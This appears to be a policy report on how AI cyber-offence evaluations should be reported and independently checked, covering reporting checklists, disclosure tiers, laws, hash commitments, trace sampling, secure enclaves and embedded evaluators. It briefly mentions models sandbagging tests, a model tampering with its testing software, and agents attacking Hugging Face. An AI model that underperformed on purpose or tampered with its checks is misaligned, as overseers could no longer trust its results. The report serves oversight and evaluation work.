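| Safeguards | Which were on, and how often the model refused | Mistaking a refusal for inability |
| Checkpoint | The exact version, the test dates and any difference from the released model | Applying a weaker version's result to the product |
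| Uncertainty | The number of runs, the margin of error and any excluded runs | Reading a chance difference as a lead |
| Traces reviewed | How many, by whom, and what they found | Counting a looked-up flag as a successful attack |
| Known faults | Broken tasks, mistakes in the set-up and missing defences | Blaming or crediting the model for a fault in the test |
| Result that would have changed the decision | The score or finding, fixed before the test | Accepting a conclusion that any score could have supported |

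For the first item, the Frontier Model Forum recommends that companies describe the whole chain of steps in an attack. A reader can then see which steps a test covers. An exploit-writing benchmark, for example, does not cover entering a company's network or moving through it unnoticed.

Some items take only a sentence to report. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, reported that it had access to two early versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, with the developer's biological content filter off. Cyber testers could state the same kind of details, which would have prevented much of the confusion over the two versions of Mythos Preview.

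The human baseline needs the most adaptation for cyber evaluations. In a biology quiz it is usually the experts' average score, but in a hacking suite it is based on how long people take to complete the tasks. The longest tasks often have the fewest timings, so the report should state how many people were timed for each range of task lengths.

The last item is the hardest for developers to satisfy. Suppose a developer decides in advance that a model is below a danger threshold if it solves fewer than half of 100 tasks. The model solves 45, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 35% to 55%. The model is below the threshold if the rule applies to the score, but not if it applies to the top of the interval. A developer that chooses between these two rules after seeing the result can reach whichever conclusion it prefers.

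A low score can rule out a capability only if the test was easier than the real attack and the agent had enough help and budget. A high score on such an easy test is weak evidence of danger and a reason to test further. The report should therefore give separate thresholds for ruling out the capability and for concluding that it is dangerous.

One reasonable objection to fixed thresholds, which Reed and colleagues accept, is that evaluators may prefer to weigh all the evidence together while the science is immature. They suggest publishing an indicative set of results that would signal a higher risk, which the developer could later revise with an explanation. This is less rigid than a binding rule, but readers could still see when the developer had changed its criteria.

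*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), adds that evaluators should disclose their relationship with the developer. For cyber evaluations, this should include any payment or early access, and whether the developer could stop publication.

Researchers at Princeton argue that a report should also show how much each task's result varies between runs. They tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. Readers could also use the results for each task to estimate how much an attacker would gain from extra attempts.

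### What a series over time needs

A report of a single result can omit the test suite's history, but a report that adds a result to a series should give the suite's version number and list the tasks added or dropped since the previous result. Suppose a model solves 20 of 50 tasks, and the suite's owner then removes 10 tasks that no model has ever solved. The score rises from 40% to 50% without any change in the model. Removing those tasks may be right if they were impossible, but the owner should then rescore the older models on the remaining 40.

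If the owner reruns older models because the tasks have changed, the report should list those models, their old and new scores, and whether each rerun used the same checkpoint.

The owner should also publish null results, meaning tests that found no improvement. Suppose four models come out at three-month intervals and score 20%, 21%, 19% and 35%. If the owner publishes only the first and last scores, progress looks like a steady 5 points a quarter, when the score actually stayed about the same for six months and then jumped 16 points in the next three. A defender deciding how quickly to prepare would want to know whether progress was steady or sudden.

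### The list applied to OpenAI and AISI

The table shows how the list applies to OpenAI's published account of its cyber tests, mainly the GPT-6 Astra tests described in the model's system card and related statements, and to AISI's report on the Zero Energy range.

| Item | OpenAI | AISI on Zero Energy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threat addressed | The "Critical" level in OpenAI's own framework | Takeover of a hardened company network without human help |
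| Tasks | Public exploit-writing tasks, a private test built from recent flaws, and expert-led assessments | One private network |
| Sample task | Anyone can read the public benchmark's tasks | The objective and the network's main sections |
| Human baseline | Earlier OpenAI models serve as the comparison | Security reviewers found no complete route through the network |
| Attempts | One success in 16 is enough to pass an internal range | 12 for each Astra model |
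| Token budget | Under 12 hours for one exploit | A median of 73.1 million tokens and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Scaffold | Experts directed the work in one assessment | A machine with hacking tools, network access and no login credentials |
| Safeguards | Off for the highest scores | Off for GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Checkpoint | A warning that older models' scores may come from later versions | A pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra |
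| Uncertainty | A pass on a range hides how often the model succeeds | Exact counts, including one excluded run |
| Traces reviewed | Two previously unknown flaws that the model found and used | How the agents exploited a router fault |
| Known faults | Possible contamination of public benchmarks | The router fault, one set of disabled protections and no security staff |
| Result that would have changed the decision | A threshold described in words | A failed prediction that no model released in 2026 would solve the range |

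AISI's report is easier to interpret than OpenAI's because a reader can calculate a margin of error from the run counts, work out the cost of an attack, and discount the result for the router fault. Its main weakness is that it covers only one network, which more detailed reporting could not fix. OpenAI's tests cover more skills, but a reader learns less about how reliably the model performs each one.

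Under STREAM's rules, OpenAI's system card would have to reproduce a task to get credit for a sample, even if the task is already public. Readers can already look up the public tasks, so a better sample would be one from the private test of recent flaws, published after the software's maintainers have released a patch.

The last row is not fully satisfactory in either column. AISI's prediction was a useful public test of its judgement, but AISI doesn't decide whether to release a model. OpenAI does, and Reed and colleagues report that it sets "indicative thresholds" in advance but had kept them internal as of their review of the o3 card. Publishing the cyber thresholds would let readers judge whether a "Critical" rating, or the absence of one, followed from the results.

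### When a report gives away too much

Detailed reports can help attackers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts information about biological tests into three tiers by who should see it. The right-hand column below extends the tiers to cyber, which the Forum hasn't done in that document.

| Tier | Biological tests | Cyber details that would fit |
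| --- | --- | --- |
| Public | Research question, general methods, models tested, an example task, main findings and limitations | Number and type of tasks, attempts, token budget, checkpoint, safeguards, success rates and known faults |
| Trusted networks, such as government agencies and other developers | Full threat models, detailed methods and how testers enhanced the model | Custom scaffold code, full transcripts, and detailed results for the most dangerous skills |
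| Private, for those who must fix the problem | Specific weaknesses in a model, private datasets and training data | Working exploits, unpatched flaws, ways around safeguards, and unreleased tasks |

The scaffold is the most disputed item. The Forum puts details of model enhancements, including scaffolding, in the middle tier, but notes that many experts would make them public. McCaslin and colleagues want a detailed public account but, where that would be dangerous, would accept a statement from an independent body that had seen the details. For cyber, evaluators could reasonably publish the scaffold's name, tools and budget, and share any custom code only with trusted networks. Readers can hardly interpret a score without a general description of the scaffold, and such a description gives attackers little because they can already download capable hacking scaffolds such as EnIGMA.

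Eventual disclosure is easier in hacking than in biology because maintainers can patch a software flaw, which makes its details much less dangerous. The Forum suggests releasing a model's specific weaknesses more widely after a fix or a set period, such as 12 months. A cyber report could use the same rule for flaws in the target software, allowing time for users to install the patch. The Forum's private tier includes the model's developer and security agencies. A cyber report would also need to include the maintainers of the target software, such as a web browser, because they most urgently need to know about its flaws.

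ISED considers some cyber datasets too dangerous to publish. It recommends that evaluators describe how they made and checked the data, and perhaps provide a synthetic example, which can serve as the sample task for a private suite. A synthetic example is less convincing than a real task because the suite's owner can make it look as realistic as they like. The owner should therefore say how difficult the example is compared with the real tasks.

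The Forum also lets the tier depend on the result. If a model has crossed a danger threshold, the evaluator might publish little beyond the overall risk level. Some experts want more openness when a developer claims a model lacks a capability, because outsiders need to be able to challenge the claim and there should be less to hide.

It makes sense to withhold exploits and detailed findings, but doing the same with basic facts has a drawback. If a developer normally publishes its success rates and then stops, readers will guess that the model has crossed a capability threshold. They will also lose the data just when the trend matters most. An evaluator can avoid this by deciding in advance on a short list of facts to publish whatever the result, such as the number of tasks and attempts, the budget and the checkpoint.

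### What the law requires

Three sets of rules cover what developers of the most advanced models should report about severe risks. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Developers can sign the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act.

| Rules | What the public gets | What officials get |
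| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | The developer's safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | California's Office of Emergency Services gets regular summaries of risks from internal use, and reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| RAISE Act | Information about the developer's safety measures, along similar lines to SB 53 | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services gets incident reports within 72 hours |
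| EU Code | Summaries, where they are necessary for assessing or reducing the risk | The European Commission's AI Office gets a full report before the model goes on the EU market |

The fullest duties under SB 53 apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Under the law, a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight counts as a catastrophic risk only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A developer could therefore comply without publishing much about a model that makes ordinary crime easier. The law also requires it to publish only summaries of its assessments, so it can leave out the token budget, the number of attempts and most of the other items a reader would need.

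The EU Code goes further and requires every signatory to assess four risks, including cyber offence. The International Network notes that evaluations under the Code must show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The full report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These would give the AI Office, but not the public, the sample tasks that Reed and colleagues found missing in 2025. METR (2025) published a free template for a safety framework based on the Code to help developers prepare. The template covers evaluation standards and the contents of these reports.

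Developers often use a model internally for weeks or months before releasing it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, from the policy think tank IAPS, proposes a single format for the reports on internal use that the regulations require, covering a developer's safeguards and the remaining risks. Officials could get early warning of a model's hacking ability from these reports, before any system card appears. The public might see nothing until release, so a trend based on system cards will show some advances later than they happened.

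SB 53 also lets developers redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. A similar note in every cyber report would let readers tell whether the evaluator withheld a missing detail or never recorded it.

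## How outsiders can check a private result

A report can include everything a reader needs and still mislead. The suite's owner may have run it three times and described only the best run, or made a mistake that nobody else could have noticed. Outsiders can check a result in several ways, which differ a lot in what they prove.

| Check | What the checker sees | What it can prove | What it can't prove |
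| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hash published before the test | A short string, and the tasks later | The owner didn't change the tasks or rules after seeing the results | That the tasks were good or the score is true |
| Random sample | Some tasks and full traces | Faults and shortcuts aren't widespread | That there are no rare faults or unlisted runs |
| Rerun by a second team | All the tasks, and the model | Someone else can get the same score | That the tasks are free of faults |
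| Outside evaluator's own test | The model | The conclusion doesn't depend on the owner's tasks | The exact score on the owner's suite |
| Protected computer | The agreed output | The agreed software ran, and neither side saw the other's secrets | That the test was a good one |

The protected computer is less a stronger check than a way to run a test when the two sides don't trust each other.

### Committing to a test in advance

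A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string. The same file always produces the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to recover a long, unpredictable file from its string or to find a second file that matches. The owner of a private suite can therefore commit to a test without showing it:

1. The owner puts the tasks, scoring rules, number of attempts, token budget and danger threshold in one file, and adds a long random number.
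2. The owner publishes the file's hash.
3. The owner runs the test and publishes the score.
4. When the tasks retire, the owner releases the file. Anyone can hash it and compare the result with the string from step 2.

The random number prevents a developer from guessing the file's contents. If the file contained only the sentence "The threshold is 50 tasks out of 100", a developer could hash that sentence with each possible threshold and see which one matched.

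If the owner of a benchmark hashes each task separately, they can reveal ten tasks and keep the rest secret. A developer can also hash the model's weights. If each report on Mythos Preview had included this hash, readers would have seen at once that the testers had used different checkpoints.

An owner can still cheat by committing to ten suites and later revealing only the one with the most convenient score. Numbering the commitments and fixing a date for revealing all the suites would prevent this. The owner could also invent the score, and a hash can't be used to detect this. If the tasks rely on unpatched flaws, outsiders may wait a long time before they can check anything.

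### Reading a random sample

The checker must draw the sample after the owner has committed to the full list of tasks and runs. A clean sample limits how common faults can be, in the same way that ten failures in a row limit a model's true success rate. For n traces, the 95% limit is:

largest plausible share = 1 − 0.05^(1 ÷ n)

| Traces read, all clean | Largest plausible faulty share |
| --- | --- |
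| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

Regulators who get only five samples, the EU Code's minimum, could miss a very common fault. Even a larger sample is poor at catching isolated faults. If one task in a set of 100 is broken, a random sample of 20 will miss it 80% of the time.

The sample also can't include runs that the owner left off the list. To find those, the checker needs billing records or server logs. For example, these could show that the model used enough tokens for 30 runs when the owner listed 12.

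Reading traces takes time that investigators often don't get. Three outside researchers investigated after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in July 2026. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the researchers had six days on site and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the output of the agents they used was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Sixty traces that people have read carefully are probably better evidence of how common a fault is than an AI summary of thousands.

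### Rerunning the test or running a different one

A second team that reruns the suite can catch a misrecorded score, a wrongly described scaffold, or the best of several runs reported as if it were the only one. With 100 tasks and one attempt at each, two accurately reported runs can differ by as much as 14 points by chance, so a score of 60% followed by one of 50% isn't evidence of cheating.

A rerun also repeats any fault in the tasks. A second team using AISI's Zero Energy network would have encountered the same misconfigured router and might have reported the same perfect score without noticing the misconfiguration.

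An outside evaluator that uses its own tasks avoids this problem, so it helped that AISI and Irregular used different tests on GPT-6 Astra. But the evaluator then risks exposing its tasks to the developer.

### Testing inside a protected computer

A secure enclave is a protected environment inside a computer chip. It encrypts everything it holds in memory, so even the company that owns the computer can't read the data. The chip also has a secret key from the factory, which it uses to sign a hash of the software it is running. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how a developer and an evaluator can use one:

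1. One side rents the enclave and starts the agreed software.
2. Each side requests the signed hash and compares it with the value it expects. If the software is open source, anyone can rebuild it to work out that value.
3. The developer uploads the model and the code that runs it, and the evaluator uploads the prompts and the evaluation code, all encrypted.
4. Each side reviews the other's code. Either can black out trade secrets if the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
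5. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to whichever side they agreed should have it.

In 2024, OpenMined, the non-profit that develops the software, tried an early version with AISI and Anthropic. The trial used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a biology dataset, so neither side risked exposing real secrets.

In the 2026 pilot, AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on unreleased prompts from the AILuminate benchmark, some of them about cyberattacks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts. The technical report gives no scores, so readers can use the pilot to judge the procedure but not the model. Trask and colleagues put the extra computation below 5% and say that legal agreements and code review are now the main obstacle.

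The protection depends on the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer not working together to break it. In the pilot, Google was both the cloud provider and the model's developer, and its services signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running. Some of Google's code was also too hard to replace with open-source code, so AVERI agreed to go ahead without being able to inspect all of it. The set-up gave good protection against accidental leaks, but AVERI still had to trust Google not to look on purpose.

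An enclave doesn't show that the uploaded model is the one customers use. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes hardware that could verify which model an evaluator is testing without revealing the model's details. The hardware could also prove that a developer had run particular tests at regular intervals during training, making it harder for the developer to leave bad results out of a series.

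Google's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), describes the method as particularly important for sensitive tests such as those for cybersecurity. But the pilot used written prompts and a small model on a single graphics chip. A hacking agent has to send commands to a target and read the replies, so the target network would have to run inside the protected environment or connect to it through a channel that both sides had approved.

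Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave would stop automatically if a model tampered with the software testing it, because the hash would no longer match. But the hashes they describe are taken when the software loads, so it is unclear how they would reveal a later change.

In March 2026, the US government's CAISI signed an agreement with OpenMined to research the same technology for testing models when the model, data or benchmark must stay confidential, including for national security reasons. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) describes only the agreement's aims, and CAISI doesn't appear to have published any results.

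### How much access an evaluator needs

Keeping the tasks secret doesn't help much if the evaluator has only two days and the model refuses to hack. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose three levels of access, each of which includes everything in the one before.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
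| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AL1 | Its outputs and reasoning, with filters off, plus versions without safety training and checkpoints from during training | System prompt, sensitive topics in the training data, how well the filters work, and statements about the developer's own results | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Further training on the evaluator's data, and the probability of each output token | Tool settings and a detailed account of the developer's test methods | At least 20 business days |
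| AL3 | The model's internal calculations | Full internal reports and transcripts, scaffold design and the contents of the training data | More than 20 business days |

They match these levels to three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU Code. The figure of 20 business days also comes from the Code. Actual access has been much shorter. In 2025, AISI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, had access to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for less than a week.

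For hacking tests, the most important item is a version of the model with its filters off, which AL1 already includes. Without it, an evaluator may measure only refusals, as in the filtered ExploitGym runs. Token probabilities reduce noise on questions with short answers but probably help less with an attack that takes thousands of steps. AL3 would help most if evaluators suspected a model of sandbagging, or deliberately performing below its ability.

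Developers have reasons to hesitate before giving outside evaluators more access, since token probabilities can reveal a model's size and an evaluator that works for several companies may carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think that developers can manage these risks with controlled interfaces, on-site work and confidentiality agreements, and that AL2 is feasible now.

Outsiders' access to models was still uneven in the cyber evaluations of 2026. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards and published its method, but the tests lasted only four days. At a median of 15.4 hours each, the 12 runs would have taken about eight days one after another, so AISI must have run several at once. The short testing period left little time to study the first results and change the set-up. Irregular didn't date its runs of GPT-6 Astra. CAISI could test Kimi K3 without its developer's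 cooperation because the model is open-weight. Outsiders may therefore get better-checked results for open models than for the stronger closed ones.

### Evaluators inside the company

Outside tests can't show that a developer ran an evaluation five times and published only one result. Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access to its internal systems, might be able to find this out. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to embedded evaluators.

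Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun work with "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI announced its own arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The most detailed public terms are those for METR's work at Anthropic, reported in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, and for Apollo's work at OpenAI.

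| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Office space, company hardware and roughly the same systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, evaluation results and monitoring records |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
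| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can challenge in public | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of a risk report, needs approval to publish.

OpenAI's terms fall short of what its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September, which was also "employee-like access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for such work yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships,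 and that assessors can ask to speak to staff it hasn't already approved. Mother Jones adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams. (Its parent company is suing OpenAI.)

Under the terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo could publish what OpenAI staff told it only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it independently. Suppose an employee told Apollo that OpenAI had repeated a test until the score looked better. If OpenAI declined to confirm this, Apollo could say so and explain how that limited its conclusions, but readers would not learn what was missing unless Apollo could establish it independently.

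*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) uses the term "meta-transparency" for Apollo's right to describe such limits. This right is valuable because a reader who knows what an assessor couldn't see won't mistake a lack of reported findings for a clean result.

These schemes don't yet do much to help outsiders check cyber scores. OpenAI's first assessments focus on whether models behave as intended and whether safeguards and monitoring would catch them if they didn't. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes similar tasks for all four organisations, and none of those tasks is to recheck how well a model hacks. METR's risk assessments at Anthropic could cover hacking, but its announced role isn't specifically to audit cyber results.

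### Who pays, who chooses and who may publish

Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. That is a sensible minimum, but it doesn't stop a company that picks its own evaluator from avoiding critical ones. NDTV reports that experts worry about this, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. Anthropic later became more open in the negotiations.

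An evaluator can also have interests beyond its fee. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The main audience for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's own researchers, and he thinks it looks much like contract work. It may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it carries less weight as an independent check. OpenMined's software was meant to keep Google from seeing AVERI's prompts, yet OpenMined lists Google among its early funders in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. Open-source code makes this less worrying because others can inspect it.

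Some rules also let a company decide when it needs an outside check. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's safety policy requires an outside review of a risk report if the model is "highly capable" and Anthropic considers the report "significantly redacted". An independent body would be a better judge of whether the redactions were significant.

Companies can't rely on internal auditors in place of outside checks either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 AI companies, and seven got 0% on internal audit. The scores measure written commitments, so some companies may do more than they promise. The White House accord's external auditors would help outsiders only if they published their findings.

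Ideally, a public body would choose the auditor and pay it from a fund that all developers contribute to. This resembles the proposal to involve government-funded research centres in the US classified process. If a developer chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor should at least have a fixed contract that the developer can't end over an unwelcome finding, and the right to publish without approval. The right to publish matters most to outsiders, who can allow for a known bias only if they can read the report.

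### A minimum package and its cost

Outsiders should expect a prior commitment, a random sample, a rerun and an outside test before relying on a private cyber score for an important decision. The owner should also give the checker a log of every run, and the checker should disclose who paid and what the owner redacted.

The estimate below is for one model tested on 100 narrow tasks and one cyber range. It assumes experts cost $150 an hour and uses the computing costs from AISI's tests, about $10 per narrow task and $168 per range run.

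| Part | Work | Approximate cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commitment | Hash the tasks, rules and model weights | Almost nothing |
| Random sample | Check 20 tasks at five hours each and read 60 traces at one hour each | $24,000 |
| Rerun | Repeat each narrow task once and the range 12 times | $3,000 |
| Outside test | Two people for 20 business days, using tasks they already have | $48,000 |

The total is about $75,000, close to the cost of Lyptus's whole open study of time horizons. Checking four models a year would cost $300,000, or about 3% of the $10 million CAISI receives annually. The estimate leaves out the computing for the outside test, the developer's staff time and the work of building new tasks.

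A cheaper version without the outside test would cost about $27,000 and would be enough for routine updates to a trend, where the main risks are a scoring error or a change in the test. The full package makes more sense when a developer claims a model is just below a danger threshold, because rerunning the developer's own tasks can't show whether they were too hard or missed the dangerous skill.
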